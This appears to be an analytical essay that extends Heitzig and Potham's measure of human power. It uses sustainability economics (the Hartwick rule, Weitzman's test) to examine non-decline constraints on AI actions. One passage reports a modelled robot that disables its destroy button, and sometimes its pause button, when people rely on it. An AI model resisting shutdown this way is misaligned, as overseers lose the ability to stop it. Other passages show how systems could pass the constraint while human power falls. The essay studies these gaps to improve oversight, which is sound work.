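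Heitzig and Potham's time aggregate T turns into maximin when η, its aversion to uneven paths, grows without bound, because T divided by η then approaches the lowest P on the path. Heitzig and Potham do not take this limit, so the following two lines are an addition to their paper. Let m be the lowest P, and let u be the number of steps until it occurs. No score is higher than 2^(−ηm), and the score at step u is exactly that high, so

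γ_r^u · 2^(−ηm) ≤ D₀ + γ_r D₁ + γ_r² D₂ + … ≤ 2^(−ηm) / (1 − γ_r)

m + log₂(1 − γ_r)/η ≤ T/η ≤ m + u · log₂(1/γ_r)/η

Taking minus the logarithm of the first line and dividing by η gives the second. As η grows, everything added to m shrinks to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year and the worst year a century away, if η = 1.1, the value in the gridworld experiment, T/η lies between 6.0 bits below m and 1.3 bits above it. If η = 100, it lies within 0.07 bits of m.

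T can rank two paths the same way as maximin long before that. For example, suppose one path stays at 10 bits for four generations and another runs 10, 9, 14, 14. With a discount factor of 0.74 per generation, which is about 0.99 a year for thirty years, T ranks the uneven path higher at η = 1.1 because of its later gains. At η = 1.2, T ranks the steady path higher, as maximin does.

As η goes to infinity, the effect of discounting disappears, so a loss of power in the distant future counts as much as one today. At ordinary values of η, it counts for far less. P in a single bad year a thousand years from now would have to be about 13 bits lower than today if η = 1.1, or one bit lower if η = 14.5, for that year to add as much to the sum as the present year does.

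The limit has a serious drawback when the future is uncertain. With ρ = 1, the same reasoning shows that L divided by η approaches the lowest P in any future that has a positive probability, however small. Nearly every action has some tiny chance of leaving everyone powerless, so nearly all actions would tie. Suppose P will stay at 10 bits forever, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it immediately drops to 0 and stays there. At η = 1.1, this prospect has the same L as a guaranteed 9.997 bits. The equivalent is about 9.5 bits at η = 2 and 0.2 bits at η = 100.

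## The reinvestment rule applied to human power

On the best path in Solow's economy, the share β of output that people invest equals the rent from the resource. Hartwick could therefore turn this abstract result into advice that any country with an oil field should invest the rent from it. People have some power because others need their work. AI systems wear away that power, and whoever replaces those people makes a gain. The advice for human power would be, roughly, to invest that gain in other means of control, so that later generations might have as much power as earlier ones.

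### Why investing the rent keeps consumption constant

In a competitive market, the resource sells for its *marginal product*, the extra output from using one more unit. In Solow's formula this is βQ/R, so if extraction costs nothing, the yearly rent on R units is βQ. Owners who leave a unit in the ground gain the rise in its price, while those who sell it today earn interest on the proceeds. They will sell some now and keep some for later only if the price rises at the rate of interest, which is called the *Hotelling rule*. The interest rate here is the marginal product of capital, αQ/K.

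Let g_Q, g_R and g_K be the yearly growth rates of output, resource use and capital. Then

g_Q − g_R = αQ/K (Hotelling rule)

g_Q = α·g_K + β·g_R (output formula)

g_K = βQ/K (people invest the rent)

Putting the last equation into the one above it gives g_Q = β(αQ/K + g_R). By the Hotelling rule, the term in brackets equals g_Q, so g_Q = β·g_Q. Since β is below 1, g_Q must be zero. Output therefore stays constant, and so does consumption, which is (1 − β)Q. In the earlier example, the price of the resource rises from 0.50 to 1.34 over the first century while yearly use falls in proportion, so the rent never changes.

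The result doesn't depend on this formula. *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen, 2002) allows any number of assets, including knowledge and natural resources. *Net investment* is the total value, at current prices, of all changes in the amounts of these assets, so new machines count as positive and used-up oil as negative. Hartwick's rule keeps this total at zero. If population and technology are constant and markets are competitive, utility stays constant for as long as people follow the rule.

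Conversely, if utility is constant forever on a path that wastes nothing, then net investment is zero at every moment. Constant utility for a limited time doesn't show that people are following the rule, because they could be keeping consumption up by running down their capital. Even constant utility forever doesn't show it if people invest more than they need to and never enjoy the benefit.

### What following the rule does not guarantee

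Hartwick wrote that investing all the rent "implies intergenerational equity". Asheim and colleagues call this a myth, and their counterexample fits the same economy. The highest consumption it can sustain is 3.49, but suppose people decide to consume 4. They invest 0.44 a year, which is the whole rent at that level of output, and consumption stays at 4. But the rule only sets the share of output they invest and doesn't prevent output from being too high. They start by using the resource almost four times as fast as they should, and it runs out after 43 years. They could then live off their remaining capital for about thirty more years before they had nothing left. To sustain a consumption of 4 forever, they would have needed 338 units of the resource instead of 100.

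This path is wasteful, because people use the resource quickly until it runs out and then have machines standing idle. But the rule can also fail on an efficient path. In another example by Asheim and colleagues, people follow the rule for a while, then consume so much that capital and the resource run out at the same moment, and consume nothing afterwards. This path is efficient because no one could have more without someone else having less. Yet even while people are investing the full rent, they may be consuming too much to sustain. This is partly because the resource's value today depends on what people will do with it in the distant future. If distant generations are going to consume very little, the resource is cheap now, and investment can appear to cover its loss when it does not.

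Negative net investment also doesn't prove that a generation is consuming more than can be sustained. Suppose one generation invests less than the rent, the next ones consume little and invest heavily for a very long time, and their successors follow the rule. Asheim and colleagues show that the resource stock needed to support all of this can be large enough to sustain the first generation's consumption forever. They also report Pezzey's proof that, in a society that maximises utility discounted at a constant rate, negative net investment does show that the current level of utility cannot last. The sign of net investment is also reliable on any efficient path where utility only rises or only falls. A long, steady failure to reinvest is therefore still a bad sign, though a single year's figure proves little.

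The assumption of constant technology matters most for AI. If the output from given inputs changes by itself at rate g, the equations above give g_Q = g + β·g_Q, or g_Q = g/(1 − β). With β = 0.1, progress of 1 percent a year makes consumption rise by 1.1 percent a year under the rule, and a deterioration of 1 percent makes it fall by 1.1 percent, even though people invest the full rent in both cases. Economists can avoid the problem by treating knowledge as one of the stocks and research as investment in it. But Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Hartwick Rule*, an earlier version of the same study, point out that this works only if all technical change comes from identifiable stocks with market prices, an assumption they call unrealistic.

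Asheim and colleagues conclude that the rule is better as a description of a fair and efficient path than as a guide to following one. People could rely on it only if they already knew enough to plan such a path without it. They would have to know that markets will always be competitive, that their successors will keep investing the right amount, that the current level of consumption is feasible, and that technology will not change by itself.

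### Countries that spent their rents

*Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion* (Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva, 2005) examines whether 70 countries followed the rule between 1970 and 2000. It compares each country's estimated produced capital (such as buildings and machines) in 2000 with what the country would have had if its net investment had equalled its rents from oil, gas, coal and nine minerals every year. A positive figure in the last column means the country invested less than the rule required.

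| Country | Average rents as a share of GDP | Change in produced capital in 2000 if the country had followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 32.6% | +358.9% |
| Venezuela | 27.7% | +272.1% |
| Gabon | 24.1% | +80.3% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 23.6% | +182.1% |
| Chile | 9.5% | −3.0% |
| Malaysia | 8.3% | −52.7% |
| South Korea | 0.6% | −93.5% |

None of the seven countries whose rents averaged more than 15 percent of GDP followed the rule. Across the sample, the gap was about nine points larger for each additional percentage point of rents. Chile and Mexico followed the rule almost exactly, and Malaysia, Indonesia and China invested much more than their rents. Hamilton and colleagues also cite Botswana, which invested its diamond wealth and held revenue abroad when it could not spend the money well at home.

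In their summary, Hamilton, Ruta and Tajibaeva say Nigeria would have been "five times as well off" under the rule, which overstates the result. Its capital would have been 4.6 times as large, but income does not rise in proportion to capital. In a Solow economy with an exponent of 0.5 on capital, 4.6 times the capital would slightly more than double output. In the abstract of the published version, *Capital Accumulation and Resource Depletion* (2006), they make the claim only about produced capital.

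The figures are also rough. The World Bank's data left out marginal extraction costs, so the estimated rents are probably too high. The calculation assumes that every dollar of investment would have been productive, and it ignores any rents that countries spent on education. Most importantly, it shows how much capital the rule would have produced and who failed to follow it, but it cannot show that following the rule keeps consumption constant. The finding that matters for human power is that where rents were largest, those who received them did not reinvest them.

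### People's leverage as the exhaustible resource

Employers need workers, governments need officials and taxpayers, and armies need soldiers. This gives those people *leverage* when they bargain, strike, resign or refuse an order. An AI system that can do their work reduces that leverage, even if they keep their jobs, because the employer has an alternative.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any work people can, to coal and oil. Drago says that AGI takes immense wealth to exploit, that a few companies will control it, and that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine (2025), in the series of essays that replaced it under the same title, warn that automating all work would remove the economy's need for ordinary people. To apply Hartwick's rule, the comparison has to be reversed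 so that people's leverage, rather than AI, is the oil, and AI uses it up.

The recast rule would be to take the gain from replacing people and invest it in means of control. Heitzig and Potham's papers contain no reinvestment rule, so this is an addition to their work as well as to Hartwick's. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $40,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000. The rent is the $35,000 saved each year. Under the rule, that money would go into things like training, courts, inspectors who can examine AI systems, or voting shares.

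Leverage resembles an oil field only in part. The owner of an oil field can save the oil by leaving it in the ground, but workers cannot save their leverage by refusing to use it, since it disappears when a rival firm or country shows that machines can do the job. A strike also does not use up leverage the way burning uses up oil. In these respects leverage is more like the value of a patent, which collapses when someone invents a better product. The number of roles that only people can fill is more like an oil reserve. Each automated role reduces that number, and bringing people back may take years once the training schools have closed. But new roles can also appear, so leverage is at least partly renewable.

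A larger difference is who receives the rent. In Hartwick's model, one society owns both the resource and the capital, so the society that uses up the resource also receives the rent. But the bookkeeper loses the leverage, while the $35,000 goes to the employer, the AI company, customers who pay lower prices, or the tax authority. None of them has to spend it on the bookkeeper's means of control, and as people lose leverage, they also lose some of their ability to insist that the money be spent that way. The record of the resource-rich countries is discouraging, although seven countries is a small sample and oil revenue differs from payroll savings in many ways.

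The effect of the investment also depends on whose means of control it increases. With ξ = 1, aggregate human power P cannot exceed the power of the weakest person, so a rent that goes to anyone else can do little to raise P. In Hartwick's economy, by contrast, a machine sustains consumption equally well whoever owns it.

### Prices for leverage

Hartwick's rule works because markets make the rent on the oil used up equal to the value of the capital that would make up for it. No market does this for leverage. A government might save the same amount by replacing two thousand call-centre workers as by replacing two thousand soldiers, but soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd limit what a ruler can do to millions of people. The rents are equal but the losses of power are probably very different, so investing the rent could be ample in one case and far too little in the other.

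One could instead use *shadow prices*, which are values calculated for things that have no market. The shadow price of a means of control would be the amount by which one more unit of it raises long-term human power L. Investment would then have to make up for lost leverage in bits rather than dollars. But anyone who can calculate these prices can also calculate L and check directly whether it falls. Asheim and colleagues' verdict on the original rule therefore applies even more strongly to the recast one. The recast rule is useful for identifying possible sources of money for new means of control, and a society that never reinvests any of the rent has reason to worry. But following the rule would not establish that human power is safe.

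### When AI capability changes by itself

A simple formula shows how much investment might be necessary. Let M be people's means of control and A the capability of AI systems, both measured relative to their level today, and let the number of attainable goals be

M^μ · A^θ

The exponent μ measures how much people's own means of control contribute to their power. The exponent θ is positive if more capable AI on balance makes it easier for people to attain their goals, and negative if it makes it harder. In bits, power is μ·log₂ M + θ·log₂ A. If we assume for illustration that AI capability doubles every year, this growth changes power by θ bits a year.

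With μ = 0.8 and θ = −0.2, people lose 0.2 bits a year if their means of control stay the same, which halves their attainable goals every five years. To hold power constant, log₂ M has to rise by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 a year, so M has to grow by a factor of 2^0.25, or 19 percent, each year. With θ = +0.2, M can shrink by 16 percent a year without changing measured power.

| Years | AI capability A | M that keeps power constant if θ = −0.2 | M that keeps power constant if θ = +0.2 | Bits lost in the case θ = +0.2 if A falls back to 1 |
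|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.7 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 32 | 0.03 | 4 |

Hartwick's proof excludes this case, in which A changes without anyone in the model deciding to invest in it. When θ is negative, preserving everything people have is not enough to prevent human power from declining. For example, a hospital's doctors might keep all their skills but control less and less of what happens there, because important decisions have moved to systems they cannot follow.

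A positive θ may be the more dangerous case because the loss is hidden. After ten years, people can attain as many goals as before, but they retain less than a fifth of their own means of control. A constraint that checks only present power would still be satisfied. If AI capability then fell back to its starting level, perhaps because a company withdrew its service, people would lose 2 bits of power and could attain only a quarter as many goals. If the fall came after twenty years, they could attain only a sixteenth as many.

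### May help from AI replace people's own means of control?

Economists have a similar dispute about nature. Under *weak sustainability*, a society may deplete its forests if it builds enough factories to make up for them. Under *strong sustainability*, it has to preserve natural capital itself, because factories cannot do what forests do. Applied to human power, the weak view allows M to shrink as long as people can still attain as many goals as before, while the strong view requires that M itself not decline.

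Ordinary experience supports the weak view. Most people cannot grow their food, repair their heating or navigate by the stars, and few would say their great-grandparents were more powerful because they could. Preserving every means of control would also require clerks to keep practising long division. Heitzig and Potham's measure fits the weak view by construction, because it counts what people can attain with the AI system's help.

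But AI differs from a calculator in ways that favour the strong view. Calculators come from many makers and rarely stop working all at once, whereas a handful of AI systems might come to support most of what people do. The owner of an AI system can also change what it does from one week to the next, which isn't true of a calculator. And some means of control are worth having only because they don't depend on AI. For example, an inspector who needs the system's help to inspect it provides little protection if the system is faulty.

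The formula M^μ · A^θ also favours the weak view, because enough of A can make up for almost any loss of M. The answer changes in an economy described by Asheim and colleagues, where output is the smaller of two amounts, what people's equipment can process and what they harvest from a renewable resource. Asheim and Buchholz illustrate this with the economist Richard Norgaard's analogy of a society that lives off a forest, whose descendants may gain more from extra trees than from extra saws. If a forest with a stock of *k* units grows by k(20 − k) units a year, the most it can yield year after year is 100 units, at a stock of 10. Harvesting more than that every year eventually destroys the forest, however many saws there are.

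AI help could be like the saws, because even a brilliant assistant adds little for someone who can neither explain what they want nor tell whether they got it. If the number of attainable goals were the smaller of M and A, then once A exceeded M, even a thousandfold increase in A would change nothing, while each unit of M lost would reduce people's power by one unit. Both formulas probably hold in some cases. AI can completely replace a person's arithmetic, but it can hardly replace their ability to notice that the answer isn't what they asked for.

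Hartwick's rule is relevant wherever an efficient path with constant utility exists, whether or not one asset can replace another. If no such path exists, people cannot follow the rule forever. Asheim and colleagues describe a second myth, that the rule belongs to the weak view and fails if the strong one is right. In the forest economy, for example, people satisfy the rule by keeping both the equipment and the forest constant.

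The strong requirement, that M hold steady, is stricter than non-decline only if θ is positive. Measured power then rises by 0.2 bits a year. If θ is negative, holding M steady lets power fall by 0.2 bits a year. A society that feared both cases would need to require that neither total power nor certain means of control fall. The second requirement could be limited to the means people would need if AI help disappeared or turned against them, such as the ability to stop a system and run essential services without it. Other skills, such as the clerks' long division, could then be lost.

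### Planning for the AI system's own failure

Heitzig and Potham propose discouraging dependence without a separate requirement, by having the system plan as though it might stop working at any step, temporarily or permanently. They suggest an assumed failure rate above 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the discount factor. In their experiment γ_r is 0.99, so the rate would be more than 1 percent per step. A plan that would leave people helpless after a breakdown then lowers L immediately.

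The following invented example has one person, one-year steps, ξ = η = 1, a discount factor of 0.99, and permanent failures. If the person relies fully on the system, they have 12 bits of power while it works, but their skills decay, so they have 6 bits once it fails. If they spend some time practising, they have 11.5 bits while it works and 10 bits once it fails. The last two columns give the constant level of power that would have the same L.

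| | While the system works | After it fails | Steady equivalent, no risk of failure | Steady equivalent, 1 percent risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies fully | 12 | 6 | 12 | 7.0 |
| Keeps practising | 11.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 10.6 |

If the system assumes it will never fail, it favours full reliance. At an assumed risk of 1 percent, practising is better by 3.6 bits. The two options break even at a risk of about one in 14,000 a year, so even a small assumed risk can change the system's behaviour. This sensitivity comes from the formula for L, in which a year at 6 bits weighs as much as 64 years at 12.

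The hedge therefore depends on how accurate the world model is. In particular, the model has to predict how fast people's skills decay and what they could still do after a breakdown. There may be little evidence for these predictions until a breakdown happens. Designers also choose the assumed rate rather than estimate it, so they could set it higher for systems that support hospitals than for those that recommend films.

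For the worse possibility that the system becomes corrupted, Heitzig and Potham suggest modelling a future version of it that tries to *minimise* human power. The idea is sensible, because people who could cope with a hostile system could probably cope with one that had stopped working. Their recipe reverses the sign of P in corrupted states, and reverses the sign of L when the system passes from normal to corrupted. Taken literally, this can make L too high. If people would keep a constant power of P for a long time after the corruption, L ought to be ηP + log₂(1 − γ_r), but the two reversals give ηP − log₂(1 − γ_r). With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is 13.3 bits, so a corrupted future could look better than a normal one. Multiplying every yearly score by 1 − γ_r before adding them up would remove the error when power is constant.

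Dependence also affects whether a robot lets people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its pause and destroy buttons. The person has more power while the robot is active. A robot that raises L will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. If people rely on the robot too much, or are too likely to press the pause button, it disables that button too. In their simulation, the person has 10 extra bits of power while the robot is active, and the robot allows pausing if the chance of a pause is below about one in eleven per step.

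That threshold is probably far too high. In the proof, Heitzig and Potham raise the number of bits to a power, but in their measure the number of bits is the exponent of 2. Using the measure's formula with η = 1.1, as in the gridworld experiment, the same reliance of 10 bits gives a threshold of about one in 1,800. With a reliance of 5 bits it is about one in 38, and with 1 bit or less the robot always permits pausing. The more people depend on such a system, the less it lets them switch it off, even though an off switch is among the means of control they would most want to keep. A non-decline constraint on present power could have a similar effect, since a pause lowers the power of everyone who relies on the system.

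### Investing the gains from AI for the public

Governments could apply the reinvestment rule almost literally through a *public wealth fund*, a state-owned pool of investments. They could finance it by taxing part of the gains from automation or taking shares in AI companies, and pay the returns to citizens. This addresses the problem that people who lose leverage do not receive the rent.

A fund would mainly sustain what money can buy, and it would take years to build. A fund that earns 4 percent a year needs a million dollars to replace the bookkeeper's $40,000 salary. If the entire rent of $35,000 a year went into the fund and nothing was paid out, it would reach a million dollars after about nineteen years. Spending some of that money to support people in the meantime would make it take longer. Countries with oil face the same choice between spending and saving, and Hamilton and colleagues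 note that poor countries often cannot afford to cut consumption to save.

A fund would not sustain other people's need for the bookkeeper. Someone who earns wages can threaten to stop working, but someone who receives a dividend has nothing to withhold, so the payment depends on whoever controls the fund. Drago's argument about incentives applies to governments too, because a government that gets its revenue from a few AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to keep paying. The fund's shares carry votes, but officials cast them rather than the people who receive the dividend.

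The measure of long-term power shows this weakness. Suppose a citizen has 10 bits while the dividend lasts and 5 bits if the government cancels it for good, with η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 a year as before. If the risk of cancellation is 1 percent a year, this is equivalent to a steady 6.0 bits. Doubling the dividend might double the number of attainable goals and so add 1 bit while it lasts, but would raise the steady equivalent by only about 0.02 bits. Reducing the risk to 0.1 percent a year instead would raise it by 2.1 bits. On these numbers, it would be much better to spend money on courts, voting rights and independent trustees that make the dividend hard to cancel than on a larger dividend.

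Modern states pay pensions to millions of people whose work they do not need, and they seldom stop. Retired people vote, have working relatives, and are widely thought to have earned their pensions. If these protections would survive in an economy that needed almost nobody's work, a fund might be fairly secure. But pensions have existed only in societies where most adults worked, paid taxes and could strike, so their record does not show how long the payments would last without that leverage.

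## Testing an AI system's actions against the constraint

To follow a non-decline constraint, an AI system needs a test that accepts or rejects each action before the system takes it. A rule for investing money doesn't provide such a test for an action like reorganising a hospital's work. The system's designers have to decide which quantity may not fall and what level to compare it with.

### Four versions of the test

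| Requirement | Level to compare with | What the system compares with it |
|---|---|---|
| P never falls | P now | P after the next step |
| L never falls | L now | L after the next step |
| L never falls below its starting value | L on the starting date | L after the next step |
| Permissibility condition | P now, continued for ever | L after the next step |

The last three come from Heitzig and Potham, who give a formula only for the permissibility condition. The requirement on P is the most literal reading of "never decline".

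All four need the goal-attainment capability C for every person, goal and state. The system calculates C from its world model and its predictions of people's behaviour and its own. A small model with 10 people and 1,000 states, each also a goal, has 10 million values of C. Because the model has final states, the system can start there and work backwards one step at a time.

Requiring that P never fall takes the least additional calculation, because the system needs P only for the current state and the states one step away. But this requirement would allow an action that harms only people's grandchildren. P can also fall when people make ordinary choices. A student who could become a doctor or a lawyer gives up law by enrolling in medical school. P then falls unless new goals open up at the same moment, so the system would have a reason to keep the student undecided.

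L covers power further into the future, but it includes improvements that haven't happened yet. Suppose people have 10 bits of power and the system is about to raise this to 12 bits permanently. If it instead leaves them at 10 bits, L falls by almost 2 bits, although nobody has less power than before.

Comparing L with its starting value has the opposite weakness, because the starting value already includes expected losses. Suppose people have 10 bits of power on the starting date, but the world model predicts a permanent drop to 5 bits after 200 steps. With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this future has the same L as a steady 7.6 bits. The system could therefore lower people's power to 8 bits immediately, keep it there, and still pass the test. Engineers also have to recalculate the starting value whenever they improve the world model. Otherwise, if they discovered that they had overestimated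 people's power, the correction would look like a loss.

### The permissibility condition

Under the fourth requirement, an action is permissible if

expected value of 2^(−L(next state)) ≤ 2^(−ηP(now)) / (1 − γ_r)

Heitzig and Potham put a minus sign in front of both sides, which turns the inequality around. The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the disempowerment score D if power stays at today's level for ever. When ρ = 1, the left-hand side is the expected discounted sum of D from the next step onward. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ_r gives

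(1 − γ_r) × (E D₁ + γ_r E D₂ + γ_r² E D₃ + …) ≤ D₀

where D₀ is today's score and E stands for the expected value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next step has a weight of 1 percent, the one after it 0.99 percent, and so on, and all the weights add up to 100 percent. The left-hand side is therefore a weighted average. An action passes if the discounted average of expected future D is no higher than D today. Half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps.

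The permissibility condition is closely related to the requirement that L never fall, though Heitzig and Potham do not make this connection. Let X be the expected value of 2^(−L) after the action. If the system is certain to take this action, then 2^(−L) today equals D₀ + γ_r X. Expected 2^(−L) does not rise if X ≤ D₀ + γ_r X, which rearranges to the permissibility condition, X ≤ D₀/(1 − γ_r). The two requirements differ only if the system calculates today's L for an action other than the one it is testing, as in the example of the cancelled improvement to 12 bits. The permissibility condition accepts staying at 10 bits there because it compares the future with the power people have now.

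### Which risks pass

The next table shows the highest chance of loss at which an action is still permissible when people have 10 bits, η = 1, and the action leads to either a permanent loss or a permanent gain.

| Permanent loss | Other outcome: gain of 2 bits | Other outcome: unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 42.9% | 50% |
| 2 bits | 20% | 25% |
| 5 bits | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 10 bits | 0.07% | 0.10% |

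Losing one bit doubles D, while gaining two bits cuts it to a quarter. If p is the chance of the loss and 1 − p the chance of the gain, the average D is 2p + (1 − p)/4 times today's D. This multiplier is at most 1 when p is no more than 3/7, so a 43 percent chance of loss would narrowly fail. If the loss is instead a fall to zero bits, which multiplies D by 1,024, p can be at most about one in 1,365.

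Larger gains barely change these limits, because a gain can at most bring D down to zero. But the test still allows some risk. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving people with zero bits passes if people otherwise gain about 0.0015 bits, which is roughly one extra goal for someone with 1,024. An action that offers no gain fails even at that risk. The designers can make the test stricter by raising η. With η = 3, the highest allowed chance of losing one bit, when the other outcome is gaining two, drops from 42.9 to 12.3 percent.

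### The same test in economics

Economists interpret national income by comparing today with a discounted average of the future. Net national product is consumption plus the value of net investment. Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that in an economy that maximises discounted consumption, this figure equals the constant level of consumption that, if it lasted for ever, would be worth as much as the path the economy will actually take. *Linearised Hamiltonian as comprehensive NDP*, which states the result in terms of utility, calls this level the "stationary equivalent".

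Today's utility plus the value of net investment, measured in utility, equals the discounted average of future utility, so the average is at least as high as today's utility exactly when net investment is not negative. If −D replaces utility, the permissibility condition amounts to requiring that net investment in human power not be negative. Economists hope to use today's prices to tell whether net investment is negative, whereas an AI system with a world model would forecast the future and calculate the average directly.

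Forecasting also avoids some of Weitzman's assumptions. According to *Adjusting Green NNP to Measure Sustainability* (Asheim 1997), Weitzman's result requires a constant interest rate and no technical progress from outside the economy. *The relationship between welfare measures and indicators of sustainable development* (Asheim 2008) derives the comparison without prices. If welfare is utility discounted at a constant rate, it rises whenever the discounted average of future utility exceeds today's utility. This holds even if the economy is badly run, so it would also hold if people and machines made poor decisions.

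Passing the test does not show that the present level can last. Asheim and Pezzey independently found the same counterexample in 1994, as Asheim and colleagues recount. In it, a planner maximises discounted utility in Solow's economy, with a discount rate at which people initially consume exactly as much as the economy could sustain. For a while, net investment is positive even though people consume more than the economy could sustain. Pezzey and Withagen established in 1998, with an intricate proof, that such a discount rate exists. The test accepts this path because consumption rises at first, and the good years count for more than the long decline that follows.

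Failing the test can be more informative. If the economy maximises discounted utility, negative net investment shows that today's utility cannot be sustained. Pezzey's *One-sided sustainability tests with amenities, and changes in technology, trade and population* proves this for zero net investment too, and allows for outside changes in technology by treating time as a productive asset. When net investment is negative, the discounted average of utility is below today's level, even though the planner has chosen the path with the highest such average. Keeping utility at today's level would give a higher average, so it must be impossible.

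The same argument applies to human power. If an AI system maximises L and even its best plan fails the permissibility condition, no plan can keep expected D at today's level for ever. If a system with a different aim proposes an action that fails the condition, this shows only that the action is bad.

Governments use the economic test despite its limits. *Indicators of welfare improvement and sustainability*, published by the Norwegian government, calls the value of net investment an imperfect indicator of whether the current level of well-being can last, but says it seems to have become the established measure.

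### Passing once and passing every time

A human-power version of the counterexample shows how much a single test can miss. Suppose a government approves a plan for an AI system after testing it once. People have 10 bits of power today, and under the plan they will have 11 bits for the next 500 steps and much less forever afterwards. The discount factor reduces the weight of everything after those 500 steps to 0.66 percent, so the plan passes even if D is then almost 77 times as high as today and power is down to 3.7 bits. In terms of goals, people go from 1,024 to 2,048 for 500 steps, and then to 13.

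Repeating the test at every step catches this. Once people have 11 bits, the standard is 11 bits. The coming decline raises the average of future D above today's D, so the plan fails the test at the first step after it begins. The system must still be able to change course at that point. If the decline has become unavoidable, the system may have no permissible action left.

Without uncertainty, if every action passes the test, people in the long run have at least as much power as they had at any earlier step. This guarantee is an addition to Heitzig and Potham's paper. Let V stand for 2^(−L). Because every action passes, V never rises. It also cannot go below zero, so over an endless future it approaches some limit V*. Since D at each step equals V minus γ_r times the next V, D approaches (1 − γ_r)V*. This limit is no higher than D was at any earlier step, and a lower D means more power.

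An action can pass the test even if it temporarily reduces human power. With the same parameters, human power could fall from 10 bits to 4.3 for one step, then rise to 11 and stay there. Asheim and colleagues leave open whether the economic test has a similar property, that is, whether a society whose net investment is never negative can always sustain its current utility.

Under uncertainty, the guarantee holds only on average. If the system passes at every step, the chance that L ever falls *k* or more bits below its starting value is at most 2^(−k), by a standard result about such sequences. So the chance of ever losing 10 or more bits is at most one in 1,024, but the chance of losing at least one bit could be as high as one half.

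### What happens after an unlucky loss

The permissibility condition compares future power with current power, so the baseline changes whenever power does. Suppose the system takes the permissible gamble with a 3/7 chance of losing one bit, and people lose the bit. They now have 9 bits, and from the next step on the test requires only that they keep 9. If the same happens twice more, they have 7 bits, or 128 goals instead of 1,024. The probability of three losses in a row is about 8 percent. The system has broken no rule, and the constraint doesn't require it to restore the lost power, even if that would be easy.

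With a fixed reference, the right-hand side would use D on the starting date instead of today's D. The next table compares the two references when people started with 10 bits. The gamble is again that people permanently either lose one bit or gain two.

| Power now | Lowest steady level that passes, rolling | Lowest steady level that passes, fixed | Highest chance of losing a bit, rolling | Highest chance of losing a bit, fixed |
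|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8 | 10 | 42.9% | 0% |
| 9 bits | 9 | 10 | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 11 bits | 11 | 10 | 42.9% | 100% |

The rolling reference is more lenient than the fixed reference after bad luck and stricter after good luck. Under the fixed reference, a system that finds people at 8 bits has to bring them back to the equivalent of 10, whoever caused the loss. But if people have 11 bits, the system may reduce them to the equivalent of 10.

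The choice between a rolling and a fixed reference matters most for losses that no AI system caused. If a war or an epidemic unexpectedly lowers P from 10 bits to 6, a rolling reference makes 6 bits the new standard for every system that follows the constraint. A fixed reference would make recovery a task for all of those systems, which seems closer to what people would want from a constraint meant to last for generations. However, someone has to choose the reference date, and a date in a bad period would set a low standard permanently.

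### Baselines in impact measures

Researchers in AI safety faced a similar choice when they designed *impact measures*, which penalise a machine for changing the world more than its task requires. According to Heitzig and Potham's summary, these measures penalise deviation from a *baseline*, and two well-known examples measure which options an agent's actions rule out. Those two count the agent's own options, whereas P counts people's.

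A *starting-state baseline* is fixed at the state of the world when the machine began. Measured against it, the machine is held responsible for every later change, including those that people or the weather caused. An *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the machine had done nothing. Using it separates the machine's effects from changes with other causes, so a cleaning robot isn't blamed for a vase the cat knocked over.

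Comparing an AI system's action with inaction would often give a different result from testing whether human power declines. Suppose people have 10 bits of power, and other companies' systems are going to lower this to 8. An AI system that limits the drop to 9 bits passes the comparison with inaction but fails the non-decline test. If people would instead have reached 12 bits without the system, and its action leaves them at 11, it passes the non-decline test but fails the comparison with inaction.

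The inaction baseline also fails when machines can replace each other. If one firm's system declines to automate a job, a rival's system will automate it instead. No single system's inaction would have changed the outcome, so each system passes the test even as P falls. The baseline also fails when people depend on a system. They might have 12 bits with its help and 6 if it stopped. Measured against inaction, the system could let them drop to 7 bits and still pass.

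A non-decline test doesn't entirely avoid the question of a default, though, because today's P depends on what the system is going to do. For example, suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and a resident can attain 1,024 goals with water but only one without it. If the system plans to keep the water running, the resident has about 10 bits of power, and shutting the water off fails the test. But if the system plans to shut it off at the next step, C already takes this into account. The resident then has about 0 bits both today and after the shutdown, so power does not fall and the test accepts the shutdown.

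Heitzig and Potham do not specify which policy to assume when calculating P in their condition. The designers could calculate today's P by assuming that the system will continue the service people have now. That again requires a baseline, which someone has to update as services change.

### A model that ends

The permissibility condition has another gap, which Heitzig and Potham do not mention. Its right-hand side sums D over an endless future, but they assume a finite world model in which every path reaches a final state. Near the end of a path, the system compares a short future with an endless one, and D has fewer steps to accumulate in the short one.

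If *n* steps remain and power changes permanently at the next step, the new D may be up to 1/(1 − γ_r^n) times today's D. With η = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 bits today, this limit permits the following losses.

| Steps left | Largest loss that passes | Goals people keep out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 bits | 1,017 |
| 100 | 0.7 bits | 649 |
| 10 | 3.4 bits | 98 |
| 1 | 6.6 bits | 10 |

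The test is accurate while the end is far away but weakens steadily as the end approaches. If all paths were equally long, the designers could correct this by using the same number of steps on both sides. The problem is worse when the system can influence how soon a path ends. Suppose one action keeps people at 10 bits for another 1,000 steps, and another leads straight to a final state where they have 5 bits. In units of today's D, the long path adds up to about 100 and the short one to 32. Both pass, and a system that maximised L would also choose the short one, because its L is higher. If people started with only 6 bits, even an ending at 0 bits would pass.

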